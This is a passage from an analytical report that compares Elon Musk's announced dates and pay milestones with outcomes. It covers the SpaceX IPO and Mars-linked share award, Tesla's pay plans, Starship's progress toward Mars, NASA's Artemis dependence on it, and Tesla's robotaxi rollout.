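Most of that gain did not last. The shares had fallen to $127.44 by 27 November (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026) and recovered to $134 before the market opened on 7 December (EconoTimes, *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17*, 2026). After six months, someone who bought in the offering had roughly broken even, and someone who bought at the first day's close had lost about 17%.

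These price movements do not measure investors' confidence in the Mars plan alone, because the price also reflects Starlink's subscribers, demand for AI computing, interest rates and market sentiment. Investors cannot trade a separate share in the colony, and one who thought the Mars plan worthless could still have bought SpaceX for its satellites.

Outsiders often bear the loss when a date slips, so it matters who bought the shares. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, a commentary for securities lawyers, notes that SpaceX set aside a sizeable share of the offering for ordinary investors, who could buy through brokerages such as Fidelity and Robinhood. These buyers had the same prospectus as the professionals, with almost 40 pages of risk factors, though probably fewer of them read it. They also have little recourse if they feel misled. The company's rules require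 arbitration for most disputes and bar shareholders from bringing class actions. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must own 3% of it, a stake that would have cost about $53 billion at the offering price.

### A pay award that depends on a million people on Mars

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion restricted shares, which he holds but cannot keep or sell until he meets certain conditions. The award has 15 nearly equal parts, called tranches, each with its own target for the company's market value. The targets rise from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. Every tranche also requires SpaceX to establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants, and Musk must still be working for the company when the board certifies it.

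Meeting the first condition matters little until the second is met. At the offering price, SpaceX was already worth more than the first three targets, but Musk had earned none of the shares. If the company reached $7.5 trillion through AI alone, he would still get nothing from this award. Ervine points out that the award has no time limit, though the employment condition implies one. Musk turned 55 in June 2026, so if the colony took thirty years, he would have to be working at 85 to earn the shares.

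Musk got the right to vote the shares immediately, without waiting for the Mars goal to be met. Each share carries ten votes, so the award gives him around 15% of all votes. He hardly needed them, since his other holdings would have given him about four-fifths of the votes before the offering. The extra votes could become useful if he sold or gave away a large part of those holdings.

Published values for the award range from about $90 billion to more than $600 billion, and one report gave no value at all. The differences have simple causes:

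- Roytburg put the award at $600 billion or more, which assumes that every target has been met. SpaceX had about 12.5 billion shares before the offering. Dividing $7.5 trillion by that number gives about $600 a share, and Musk would have a billion of them. New shares issued since then would lower the figure.
- Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) includes a second award of 302 million shares. That one requires a market value of up to $6.565 trillion and data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The same method gives about $158 billion for it, which accounts for the gap between the two figures.
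- Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, arrived at $165 billion by multiplying a billion shares by that day's price. On the same basis the award was worth about $127 billion on 27 November.
- SpaceX estimated a "fair value" of $90.40 to $95.92 a share when it made the grant, or a little over $90 billion in total. It ran a simulation of how the share price might move over thirty years, the midpoint of a range from ten to fifty. Under American accounting rules, such an estimate allows for the chance of missing the market-value targets but leaves out the chance that there will be no colony.
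- Dawn's *SpaceX ties Elon Musk's compensation to Mars colonisation goal* said that nobody could determine the value, because SpaceX was still private and had no market price.

None of these figures measures what the award is worth to Musk today, because none accounts for the probability that a million people will live on Mars. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 1%, that the colony would take thirty years and that the shares would then be worth $600 billion. Discounted at 10% a year, the award would be worth about $340 million now, less than a thousandth of the headline figure.

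SpaceX had to judge in its accounts how likely it was to meet these conditions, because a company records the cost of an award like this only once it considers the operating condition probable. As of 31 March 2026, SpaceX judged both the Mars colony and the orbital data centres "improbable" and had recorded no cost for the new conditions. Accountants would expect the same judgment for any goal so far away, and a board may sensibly pursue something it thinks unlikely, so this does not show that the directors disbelieve in the Mars goal. But the assessment is more sober than anything in the mission statement, and SpaceX gave it in a document where a false statement could have legal consequences.

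The award's effect on Musk's incentives is less obvious. He already owned about five billion shares, so he gains $5 billion whenever the price rises by a dollar, with or without a colony. The award gives him a reason to build the colony even if doing so doesn't raise the share price. Shareholders who invested for the sake of Mars may welcome that, but those who invested for Starlink might worry that Musk will one day have a personal reason to spend Starlink's profits on a settlement that never earns them back. Gioino suggests that the award may have been designed at least partly to create excitement around the offering. It could serve both purposes, and it did attract attention.

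SpaceX has also changed the terms of other awards, making some harder to earn and others easier. Musk's second award replaced an earlier one from xAI that depended only on the company's value. He had already earned 25 million shares under the earlier award, worth about $3.4 billion at the offering price, and gave them up when SpaceX added the data-centre condition. Johnsen, the chief financial officer, had options that would vest if the company generated enough free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital spending. In January 2026 the board switched the test to a measure of earnings that leaves out capital spending. The new test is surely easier to meet for a company about to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, although Johnsen earned none of these options for 2025. Outsiders judging whether executives met their goals need to check which version of the goals applied.

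### Tesla's pay plans

Tesla, the electric car maker that Musk also runs, has tied his pay to ambitious milestones three times. The first two plans have results to compare with the promises. In all three, a tranche requires both a market value and some other achievement:

| Plan | Market value | Other milestones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $7.2 billion to $43.2 billion, in 10 steps | Prototypes and first production cars for the Model X and Model 3; 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 vehicles built; a gross margin of 30% for four quarters running | All met except the gross margin |
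| 2018 | $100 billion to $650 billion, in 12 steps | Any 12 of 16 targets: eight for annual revenue, from $20 billion to $175 billion, and eight for annual profit, from $1.5 billion to $14 billion | All 12 steps met by the end of 2022 |
| 2025 | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, in 12 steps | 20 million vehicles delivered; 10 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving software; one million robots delivered; one million robotaxis in service; eight profit targets, from $50 billion to $400 billion | Market value of about $1.6 trillion in June 2026, short of the first step |

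(Profit here is adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, the wearing out of equipment and the cost of paying staff in shares.)

The 2012 plan rewarded intermediate products almost directly. Musk earned part of the award when Tesla finished a prototype, another part when the first car came off the line, and so on. Missing one milestone cost him only one of ten tranches. The plan ran for ten years and set no separate date for each car, so Tesla could launch a model well behind schedule without reducing Musk's award, as long as the model arrived within the ten years.

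In 2018 Tesla was worth less than $60 billion, and many people thought a target of $650 billion was fanciful. The company passed it within about three years, but its revenue grew more slowly. By the end of 2022 Tesla had met 12 targets, all eight for profit and the lowest four for revenue. That was enough for Musk to qualify for the full award, although annual sales were about $81 billion, less than half the highest revenue target. A Delaware judge cancelled the award in 2024 because of the way Tesla's board had approved it, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. The dispute was about how the directors and shareholders had agreed to the plan, and nobody seriously denied that Tesla had met the targets required for the award.

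Musk's supporters can fairly cite this record when people call the newer targets impossible, but it covers two plans at one company, and Tesla met both by making and selling more cars, which it already knew how to do. The 2025 plan requires much more from products that were barely on sale, or not on sale at all, when shareholders approved it. Three of its four product milestones depend on driving software or robots. The existing business could reach the fourth, 20 million vehicles, since Tesla had delivered more than eight million by the time of the vote and was adding between 1.5 and 2 million a year. Reaching that milestone and a market value of $2 trillion would earn one of the twelve tranches.

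The profit targets are not tied to robots, but Tesla probably needs robots to reach the higher ones. Tesla made about $17 billion in 2024 on the plan's measure of profit. That would have to triple to reach the lowest target and grow more than twentyfold to reach the highest, which is hard to imagine from cars that people drive themselves. Unlike SpaceX's Mars award, the plan pays for partial success. If Tesla sold a million robots but never got its robotaxis working, Musk could still be paid for the robots once the company's market value was high enough.

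## Crewed flight to Mars and the rockets built on the way

Musk's share award tied to Mars has no deadline, but he has given dates for the first landing there since at least 2009, mostly in interviews. None of the dates that have passed so far was met. Over the same years, SpaceX became the world's busiest launch company, and in September 2026 it put Starship into Earth orbit for the first time.

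### The announced dates

Popular Science (2011) reported an early estimate that Musk gave the Wall Street Journal, and Nature World News (2014) reported another that he gave CNBC. *Elon Musk Wants to Put Man on Mars* (Wright, 2012) covers an interview he gave ABC's *Nightline* between the two. By 2016 Musk had a plan with stages, and *Elon Musk Details Plans for Regular Flights to Mars* (Morris, 2016) describes the first as Red Dragon, a version of SpaceX's Dragon capsule that would go to Mars as early as 2018.

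*Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026), on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, covers the plan Musk was still promoting in 2025 and the change that followed. *马斯克再次更新人类登陆火星时间表，称“大约5至7年后”能实现* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers estimates from 2020 and July 2026. The newest estimate comes from Life.ru's *Маск рассчитывает посадить Starship на Марс через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

| Announced | Aim | Date implied | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
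|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | People on Mars in 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst | 2021, or 2026 to 2031 | Best case missed | Popular Science |
| August 2012 | People on Mars in 12 to 15 years | 2024 to 2027 | Out of reach | Wright |
| June 2014 | First people on Mars in 10 to 12 years | 2024 to 2026 | Missed | Nature World News |
| June 2016 | Red Dragon goes to Mars | 2018 | Replaced in 2017 | Morris |
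| June 2016 | First crew leaves for Mars | 2024 | Missed | Morris |
| 2020 | Landing on Mars | 2026, perhaps 2024 | Missed | IT之家 |
| By 2025 | Five uncrewed Starships leave for Mars, then crews | 2026 and 2028 | Replaced in February 2026 | *Musk Embraces the Moon* |
| February 2026 | A city on the Moon first; work on a Mars city starts in 5 to 7 years | Moon city by 2036; Mars work from 2031 to 2033 | Open | *Musk Embraces the Moon* |
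| July 2026 | People on Mars in about 5 to 7 years | 2031 to 2033 | Open | IT之家 |
| December 2026 | First Starship lands on Mars, without a crew, in 5 to 6 years | 2031 to 2032 | Open | Life.ru |

SpaceX dropped Red Dragon in 2017, when it gave up on landing Dragon capsules with their engines. It put its effort into a much larger ship, which became Starship.

The slip for the first crewed landing runs from the best case of 2011 to the July 2026 estimate:

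slip = (2031 to 2033) − 2021 = 10 to 12 years

relative slip = (10 to 12) / (2021 − 2011) = 1.0 to 1.2

If the July estimate holds, the landing will have taken a little over twice as long as Musk's best case. It would be on time or up to two years late compared with 2031, the latest date in his worst case. The 2011 range was wide enough that it may turn out nearly right. His later estimates were narrower and have been less accurate, and the entire 2014 range has passed without a landing.

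The expected landing date has moved back by eight to ten months for every year that has passed since 2011. It can also change within weeks. On 10 July 2026 the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, in *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, reported that Musk planned to have people on Mars within five years and to send the first supplies to the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026. By the end of July he was saying it would take five to seven years to get people to Mars. In early December Starship had still flown no further than low Earth orbit.

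Musk often attaches conditions to his dates. Morris reports that in 2016 he said the crew could leave in 2024 if SpaceX were to "get lucky and things go according to plan". That made 2024 a best case, and anyone who treated it as the most likely year misread him. But he has kept announcing best-case dates for fifteen years, and in 2020 he said he was very confident of 2026.

### What SpaceX delivered

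SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit on 28 September 2008. By March 2026 the company had made about 650 orbital launches, nearly all with the larger Falcon 9. The Falcon 9 made almost 51% of the world's launches in 2025, according to Kluger's *A SpaceX Starship Rocket Officially Reached Orbit. Why That's So Significant* (2026).

| Result | First achieved | Does a Mars crew need it? | Who pays for it without Mars? |
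|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo to the International Space Station | May 2012 | No, though it gave SpaceX practice in orbit | NASA |
| Booster landing, then reuse | December 2015, March 2017 | Yes, to make many launches affordable | Satellite owners, NASA, the US military |
| Starlink satellites in quantity | May 2019 | No | Subscribers |
| Crew to the space station | May 2020 | Partly: it showed SpaceX can carry people safely on short trips | NASA and private customers |
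| Starship in orbit with working satellites | September 2026 | Yes | Starlink, NASA's Moon programme |
| Starship caught after a return from orbit | November 2026 | Yes, to reuse the ships that carry fuel | Starlink |

Reusing boosters is the clearest example of a step towards Mars that also made commercial sense. National Geographic reported that Musk expected reusable rockets to cut launch costs by a factor of a hundred, which would help SpaceX win satellite and supply contracts. On the night of the first booster landing, he called it "a critical step" towards a city on Mars. Prices have not fallen by nearly that much, partly because SpaceX throws away the Falcon 9's upper stage on every flight. With Starship, the company is trying to recover both stages.

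Starlink is different, because a crew could reach Mars without it. Its role in the plan is to provide money. In 2025 Musk thanked Starlink's customers for helping to pay for "humanity getting to Mars".

In the 2011 interview, Popular Science reported, Musk also said SpaceX would carry people into space within three years. It did so in May 2020, about nine years later, which is a slip of six years and a relative slip of 2. SpaceX was not to blame for all of the delay, because Congress gave NASA's crew programme less money than NASA asked for in the early years. Boeing, which NASA had hired for the same job at a higher price, first flew a crew in 2024, four years after SpaceX, and NASA brought the capsule home empty because of faults.

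Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage, called the ship, that carries the payload to orbit. SpaceX has launched the full vehicle 15 times since April 2023. It caught three early boosters in the arms of the launch tower and flew two of them again, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). It also lost the ship on three consecutive flights, 7, 8 and 9, as New Space Economy notes.

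Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September 2026, eighteen years to the day after Falcon 1 did. It released 26 Starlink satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, Scripps News reported in *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Flight 15, in November, lasted 22.5 hours. The ship released another 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower's arms caught it, according to Boyle (2026) in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. The booster's engines stopped too soon on the way back and it blew up over the Gulf of Mexico, according to ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026). SpaceX has recovered each stage, but never both from the same flight.

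SpaceX met its prospectus target for Starship's first payloads with Flight 14. In 2016, Musk had said the rocket would fly by 2022. It flew in 2023 and reached orbit in 2026, so it was one year late if he meant any flight and four years late if he meant an orbital one.

*Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) reports that one load of 26 new satellites adds about as much broadband capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches. That is already half the twentyfold gain SpaceX hopes for.

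### What is still missing

Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, reports that Starship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars. At least five must be demonstrated before a crew can travel to Mars and return.

The first is refuelling in orbit. Starship burns nearly all its propellant getting to orbit, so it has to refuel from other Starships to go further. For a Moon landing, SpaceX plans to park one ship in orbit as a depot, fill it with more than ten tanker flights, and then refuel the lander from it, according to Startmag. In November 2026 the number of flights was still unknown, and SpaceX planned to refuel in two separate orbits, according to *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026).

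Spacecraft have transferred room-temperature propellants to each other since 1978, but Starship's methane and oxygen stay liquid only when they are extremely cold. Some boils away while stored in the depot. In weightlessness the liquid also drifts around the tank instead of settling over the outlet, so the joined ships have to accelerate gently to hold it in place.

Frequent tanker flights reduce propellant loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship needs 1,000 tonnes of propellant, each tanker brings 100 and the depot loses 2 tonnes a day. Filling the ship takes twelve flights if the tankers arrive a week apart and eleven if they arrive daily. SpaceX can fly that often only if it can reuse ships quickly.

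SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside one ship. After Flight 13 in July 2026, it had not tried to move propellant from one ship to another, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026), and neither flight since has involved a second ship. The ship-to-ship test was originally due in March 2025. SpaceX postponed it to March 2026 and missed that date too, ISS Tracker reported in *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. By December 2026 the test was 21 months late.

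A settlement would require many more launches. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* reports that in May 2025 Musk outlined a plan to send 500 landers to Mars in 2033. If each lander needed ten tanker flights, SpaceX would have to make 5,500 launches for that fleet, more than eight times as many as it had made by March 2026.

The second thing still missing is a durable heat shield. A ship returning from Mars enters the atmosphere at about 12 kilometres a second, compared with nearly 8 from low orbit, and must shed more than twice as much energy per kilogram. Its tiles must also survive the earlier entry at Mars, where there is no workshop to replace them. The tankers need tiles that require no work between flights, whereas the space shuttle's took weeks or months. SpaceX said the shield appeared to work well on Flight 15, but the company has never relaunched a returned ship. How soon it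 can do so will be a stronger test.

Landing on Mars is a separate problem because the air there, about a hundredth as dense as Earth's, is thick enough to heat a spacecraft but too thin to stop a heavy one. The heaviest object anyone has landed on Mars is NASA's Perseverance rover, at about one tonne. An empty Starship weighs more than a hundred tonnes. After slowing down in the atmosphere, it would have to use its engines to land upright on rough ground, with legs instead of a tower to catch it. Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes each way, so nobody on Earth could steer the landing.

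Moon landings will give SpaceX practice landing on legs and on rough ground. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general worries the 171-foot lander could tip over near the Moon's south pole. But the Moon has no air, so a landing there can't test how a ship uses the atmosphere to slow down at Mars.

A Mars crew would also need life-support equipment that can clean the air and recycle the water for about two and a half years, using only the spares they brought. The trip takes about six months each way, and the crew would usually wait about a year and a half on Mars for the planets to line up again. Astronauts on the space station, by contrast, receive regular supplies and can be home within hours. The Moon programme won't show soon whether the equipment can last that long, because NASA does not require SpaceX to include life support in the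 lander's uncrewed trial.

The last gap is fuel for the return. SpaceX chose methane partly because people could make it on Mars from carbon dioxide in the air and buried ice, according to Space Daily's *Starship stands roughly as tall as a 40-storey building* (2026), which adds that this would take a large automatic factory. The overall reaction is:

CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₄ + 2O₂

Starship's engines burn about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for every tonne of methane. To make 1,000 tonnes of propellant, the factory would need to produce about 220 tonnes of methane, which would require about 490 tonnes of water mined as ice. Even with no losses, the reaction would take about 280 kilowatts of continuous power for 500 days, and a real plant would need several times that. In the only trial on Mars so far, a NASA device made 122 grams of oxygen.

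Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, thinks nuclear power and propulsion may be the least far-fetched way to get four astronauts to Mars within 10 to 15 years, according to IT之家. That would mean arriving between 2036 and 2041, several years after Musk's date.

### How launch windows lengthen a delay

Earth goes round the Sun in 12 months and Mars in about 22.6. Earth therefore catches up with Mars once every:

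1 / (1/12 − 1/22.6) ≈ 26 months

Ships can reach Mars with a reasonable amount of propellant only if they leave around certain times, called launch windows. The windows after the one in late 2026 open around the turn of 2029, in early 2031 and in spring 2033. A ship that misses a window has to wait about two years for the next.

The windows also limit how fast engineers can learn. If the first ship crashes on landing, SpaceX finds out about six months after launch. It then has 20 months to find the fault, change the design, build another ship and fly the tankers. If this takes 21 months, the second attempt slips by another 26 months. A careful programme might land an empty ship, then send a fuel factory, and send people only once the factory works. These three steps need three windows, so the crew would launch at least 52 months after the first ship, even if nothing fails.

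This gives Musk's recent estimates less slack than they seem to have. Five to seven years from July 2026 is mid-2031 to mid-2033. A crew that left in early 2031 would arrive within that range, but one that left in spring 2033 would arrive just after it. To send a crew in 2031 after a trial landing, SpaceX would have to launch the trial ship around the start of 2029. But in December Musk put the first uncrewed landing five to six years away, which fits a launch in 2031. If he still wants a trial first, the crew can leave in 2033 at the earliest.

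In February, Musk made the same point about the Moon. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and get there in two days, so SpaceX would have nearly 80 chances to fly there for every chance to fly to Mars.

### NASA and others who relied on the dates

NASA depends on Starship more than any other customer does. In 2021 it gave SpaceX a fixed-price contract worth $2.9 billion to build a version of Starship that would land astronauts on the Moon for its Artemis programme. NASA was then aiming for a landing in 2024, and is now aiming for 2028.

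SpaceX has kept to its contract price much better than to its schedule. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general reported in *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* that the contract's value had risen by only 6%. Because the price is fixed, SpaceX pays for most of its own overruns, but NASA still has to pay to keep the rest of the programme going while it waits. NASA had committed nearly $7 billion to landers from SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin, and the inspector general expected it to spend more than $18 billion by 2030.

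NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026) quotes the report as also saying that SpaceX's lander would not be ready for a landing in June 2027. The Journal of Space Commerce puts the lander about two years behind its original schedule, which is less than the slip in NASA's own target. Artemis II, the flight that was to take astronauts around the Moon without landing, was also delayed, and 2024 was already an ambitious date before SpaceX won the contract.

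But after the failures of 2025, the landing schedule depended on Starship's progress, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*. In October 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, said he would open the contract to competitors. In February 2026 NASA gave up on a 2027 landing, Scientific American reported in *NASA scraps 2027 Artemis III moon landing in favor of 2028 mission*. Artemis III will instead practise docking with the landers in Earth orbit. NASA's safety advisers had already warned that the old plan attempted too many new things at once, The Space Review notes, so the delay gave NASA a chance to make the programme safer. NASA now plans to choose between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's after testing them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

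Musk's Mars plans also affected the US budget. In January 2025, at the height of his political influence, he called the Moon "a distraction" and said SpaceX was going straight to Mars. The White House then proposed moving nearly $1 billion into a crash programme to send people there, and ending NASA's own Moon rocket and capsule after Artemis III. Companies and NASA centres turned to Mars projects in response, according to the Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, Februrary 2026* (2026). Congress rejected the cancellations and barred NASA from moving Artemis money into commercial transport to Mars. By December 2025 the White House wanted a Moon landing by 2028 and the beginnings of a base by 2030, with Mars as a distant aim.

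It is hard to say how much of this was due to Musk's dates and how much to his access to the president. But a plan to launch in 2026 made the programme look urgent, and some people who reorganised their work around it lost most of a year.

Private customers have waited too. Yusaku Maezawa, a Japanese entrepreneur, booked a Starship flight around the Moon for 2023 and chose artists to go with him. He cancelled in 2024, saying he could not plan his life around a launch with no clear date.

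### Two readings of the move to the Moon

On 8 February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX had "already shifted focus" to building a city on the Moon. He thought this might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for a city on Mars. The company had told its investors about the change a few days earlier and was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing as early as 2027, according to Payload's *SpaceX Delays Mars Plans in Favor of the Moon*.

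This was arguably sensible. SpaceX had a contract for the Moon, and its customer, NASA, was in a hurry and had just invited competitors to take over the work. Both destinations require refuelling, reusable heat shields and landing legs, and engineers can test them far more often on Moon missions. For the next few years SpaceX would probably be doing much the same work whichever goal it named first. Musk also said he still wanted a city on Mars.

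The timing makes people suspicious. The Space Review points out that the Moon has always been closer and easier to reach, yet for years SpaceX did not consider that reason enough to go there first. Musk announced the change in the same month that SpaceX took over xAI, a few months before it sold shares to the public. He soon described factories on the Moon that would build AI satellites. He had also promised to send five Starships to Mars in 2026, the year he changed the plan. At that point Starship had not reached orbit and SpaceX had not tried refuelling, so those flights were already out of reach. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026) lists the rocket's troubles, the Artemis contract and the merger among the likely causes.

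Some advocates of Mars settlement were dismayed. Robert Zubrin, who has campaigned for it for decades, called the change "a huge mistake". He argued that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and suspected that Musk wanted the wealth that AI data centres there might produce.

The promise of five ships in 2026 counts as replaced on either reading. Whether SpaceX has also replaced the larger goal depends on what it does next. Work on refuelling won't show this, because the Moon requires it too. Spending on a way to land in Mars's thin atmosphere, or on a factory that makes methane from ice, would be a sign that Mars is still the aim. So would sending a trial ship to Mars when the next window opens, around the start of 2029. If that window and the one in 2031 both pass without a launch while the work on the Moon and on AI satellites grows, it will be hard to describe the change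 as a reordering rather than a replacement.

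## Driverless cars: Tesla and Waymo

Tesla has forecast self-driving cars since 2016 and has renewed the forecast almost every year. Companies working on driverless cars can release new software every few weeks, and each release is an occasion to announce a new date. Tesla began carrying passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a similar service to the public in 2020.

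### What counts as self-driving

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At Level 2, software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to watch the road and stays responsible throughout. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions and must reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. A person elsewhere may still advise a Level 4 car, for instance about a blocked lane. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, points out that the standard defining these levels distinguishes such advice from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes.

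Tesla sells Level 2 software under the name Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024, and a footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that the software "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD.

Very good Level 2 software can still be a long way from Level 4. Suppose a car needs help once every 5,000 miles. An owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would step in two or three times a year and might reasonably feel that the car drives itself. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each covering 200 miles a day, would need help 40 times a day with nobody at the wheel.

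The score for Tesla's launch in Austin, Texas, depends heavily on the definition used. In January 2025 Musk announced that unsupervised FSD would launch there by June (Fortune, 2025). The service opened on 22 June with an empty driver's seat and an employee in the passenger seat, who kept a finger on a switch that could stop the car (ArenaEV, *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*). Rides without the employee began in January 2026 in "a few" cars (Claims Journal, 2026). By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running that way (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

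Tesla was on time if an empty driver's seat is enough. It was about seven months late (a relative slip of 1.4) if nobody may supervise from inside the car, and 14 months late (a relative slip of 2.8) if the whole fleet has to run that way. The second reading seems fairest, because Tesla promised "unsupervised" driving and the employee in the car was there to supervise. In July 2025, with employees still aboard, Musk told investors that Tesla had done what it said it would do.

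### Tesla's dates since 2016

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and Musk said one would cross the United States by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. These would be customers' own cars. Tesla expected to have sold about a million with suitable hardware by then, and a software update would let the owners send them out to earn fares. The forecast therefore depended almost entirely on the software, which wasn't ready.

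In July 2025 Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, subject to regulators' approval (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). Three months later the target was eight to ten metropolitan areas, with no safety drivers in at least parts of Austin, according to a summary by VectorShift.

| Announced | Aim | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
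|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla never staged the trip; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast drive without intervening at the end of 2025 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None by then; about 1,300 now, many with drivers |
| October 2024 | Owners in Texas and California can use FSD unsupervised | 2025 | Missed; now expected around the second quarter of 2027 |
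| January 2025 | Unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Began in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed; two metropolitan areas, both with an employee in the car |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Missed; seven by July 2026 |

The million robotaxis Tesla promised are almost six years late, a delay at least 3.5 times as long as the original timeline. Musk's 2025 pay plan again includes one million robotaxis as a milestone.

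Longport described the October 2025 target as a narrowing of the July one, and the reduction was large. The ten biggest US metropolitan areas contain only about a quarter of the population, so even if Tesla had fully met the October target, it would have reached at most half as many people as it forecast in July. The seven areas where Tesla now operates hold roughly 11% of Americans, and its cars cover only parts of those areas.

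Regulation explains some of the delay. California requires a permit for driverless rides, and Tesla doesn't have one. But Texas had no such requirement in 2025, so regulation can't explain why Tesla had employees in its Austin cars. In July 2026, Musk gave investors another reason for going slowly, according to AllMind. If Tesla injured even one person, he said, it would be headline news worldwide and regulators would clamp down. That is a good reason for caution, but it already applied when he made the forecast a year earlier.

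Tesla has also renewed the promise with new software versions. Each year from 2020 to 2023, Musk forecast that within the year FSD would be able to drive by itself, or more safely than a person. In the spring of 2026, he hoped to have version 15, a complete overhaul, by the end of the year and "certainly by early next year", according to Equibles. In October, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that customers would get unsupervised driving with version 15, around the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

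These forecasts may well have been sincere. Each version was much better than the last, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected to finish soon. Musk said in 2022 that the team had repeatedly thought it had a grip on the problem and then hit a ceiling. However, someone who had noticed that pattern would normally become more cautious, and his 2025 forecasts were no more cautious than the earlier ones.

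### Tesla's service in late 2026

Tesla now runs a driverless taxi service, with only passengers in the car, in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. It also lists the San Francisco Bay Area, but there an employee supervises from the driver's seat. Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, published by Tencent News. The Cybercab also runs in Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December.

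Tesla's robotaxi fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to the crowd-sourced site Robotaxi Tracker (cited in Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Coverage can be thin, as in Houston, where Tesla had 34 cars when it enlarged its service area in October (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

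Tesla's quarterly update includes a chart of paid miles but not the share of rides that are unsupervised, so outsiders have to estimate that share from the number of cars. In mid-2026, EVwire (2026) listed 196 cars in the six driverless areas and about 657 in the Bay Area, so more than three-quarters of the fleet had drivers. If the Bay Area fleet has stayed the same size, about half of today's 1,300 cars have drivers. The share of rides could differ from the share of cars because some cars are busier than others.

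Tesla's driverless mileage is growing fast. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July, and the total was close to two million by the end of September. On 2 December it announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it did not specify whether supervised miles count. The available figures show that the fleet could have reached ten million without them. It had driven about 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, with a best week of 558,000, and would have reached ten million by 2 December if weekly mileage had grown by about 18% a week from there. Musk had spoken of more than 10% a week in July, and Austin alone grew 30% in one October week, so 18% is possible but unconfirmed.

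The safety data are harder to interpret. In its first robotaxi safety report, published in October, Tesla claimed no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over those 3.1 million miles, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), in *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. But Motorhead reviewed the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and found 24 driverless Tesla crashes between May and September, one of which put someone in hospital. It is unclear why the accounts differ. Early reports can also change. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash in Austin as property damage only, then added minor injuries and a hospital visit five months later, according to Claims Journal.

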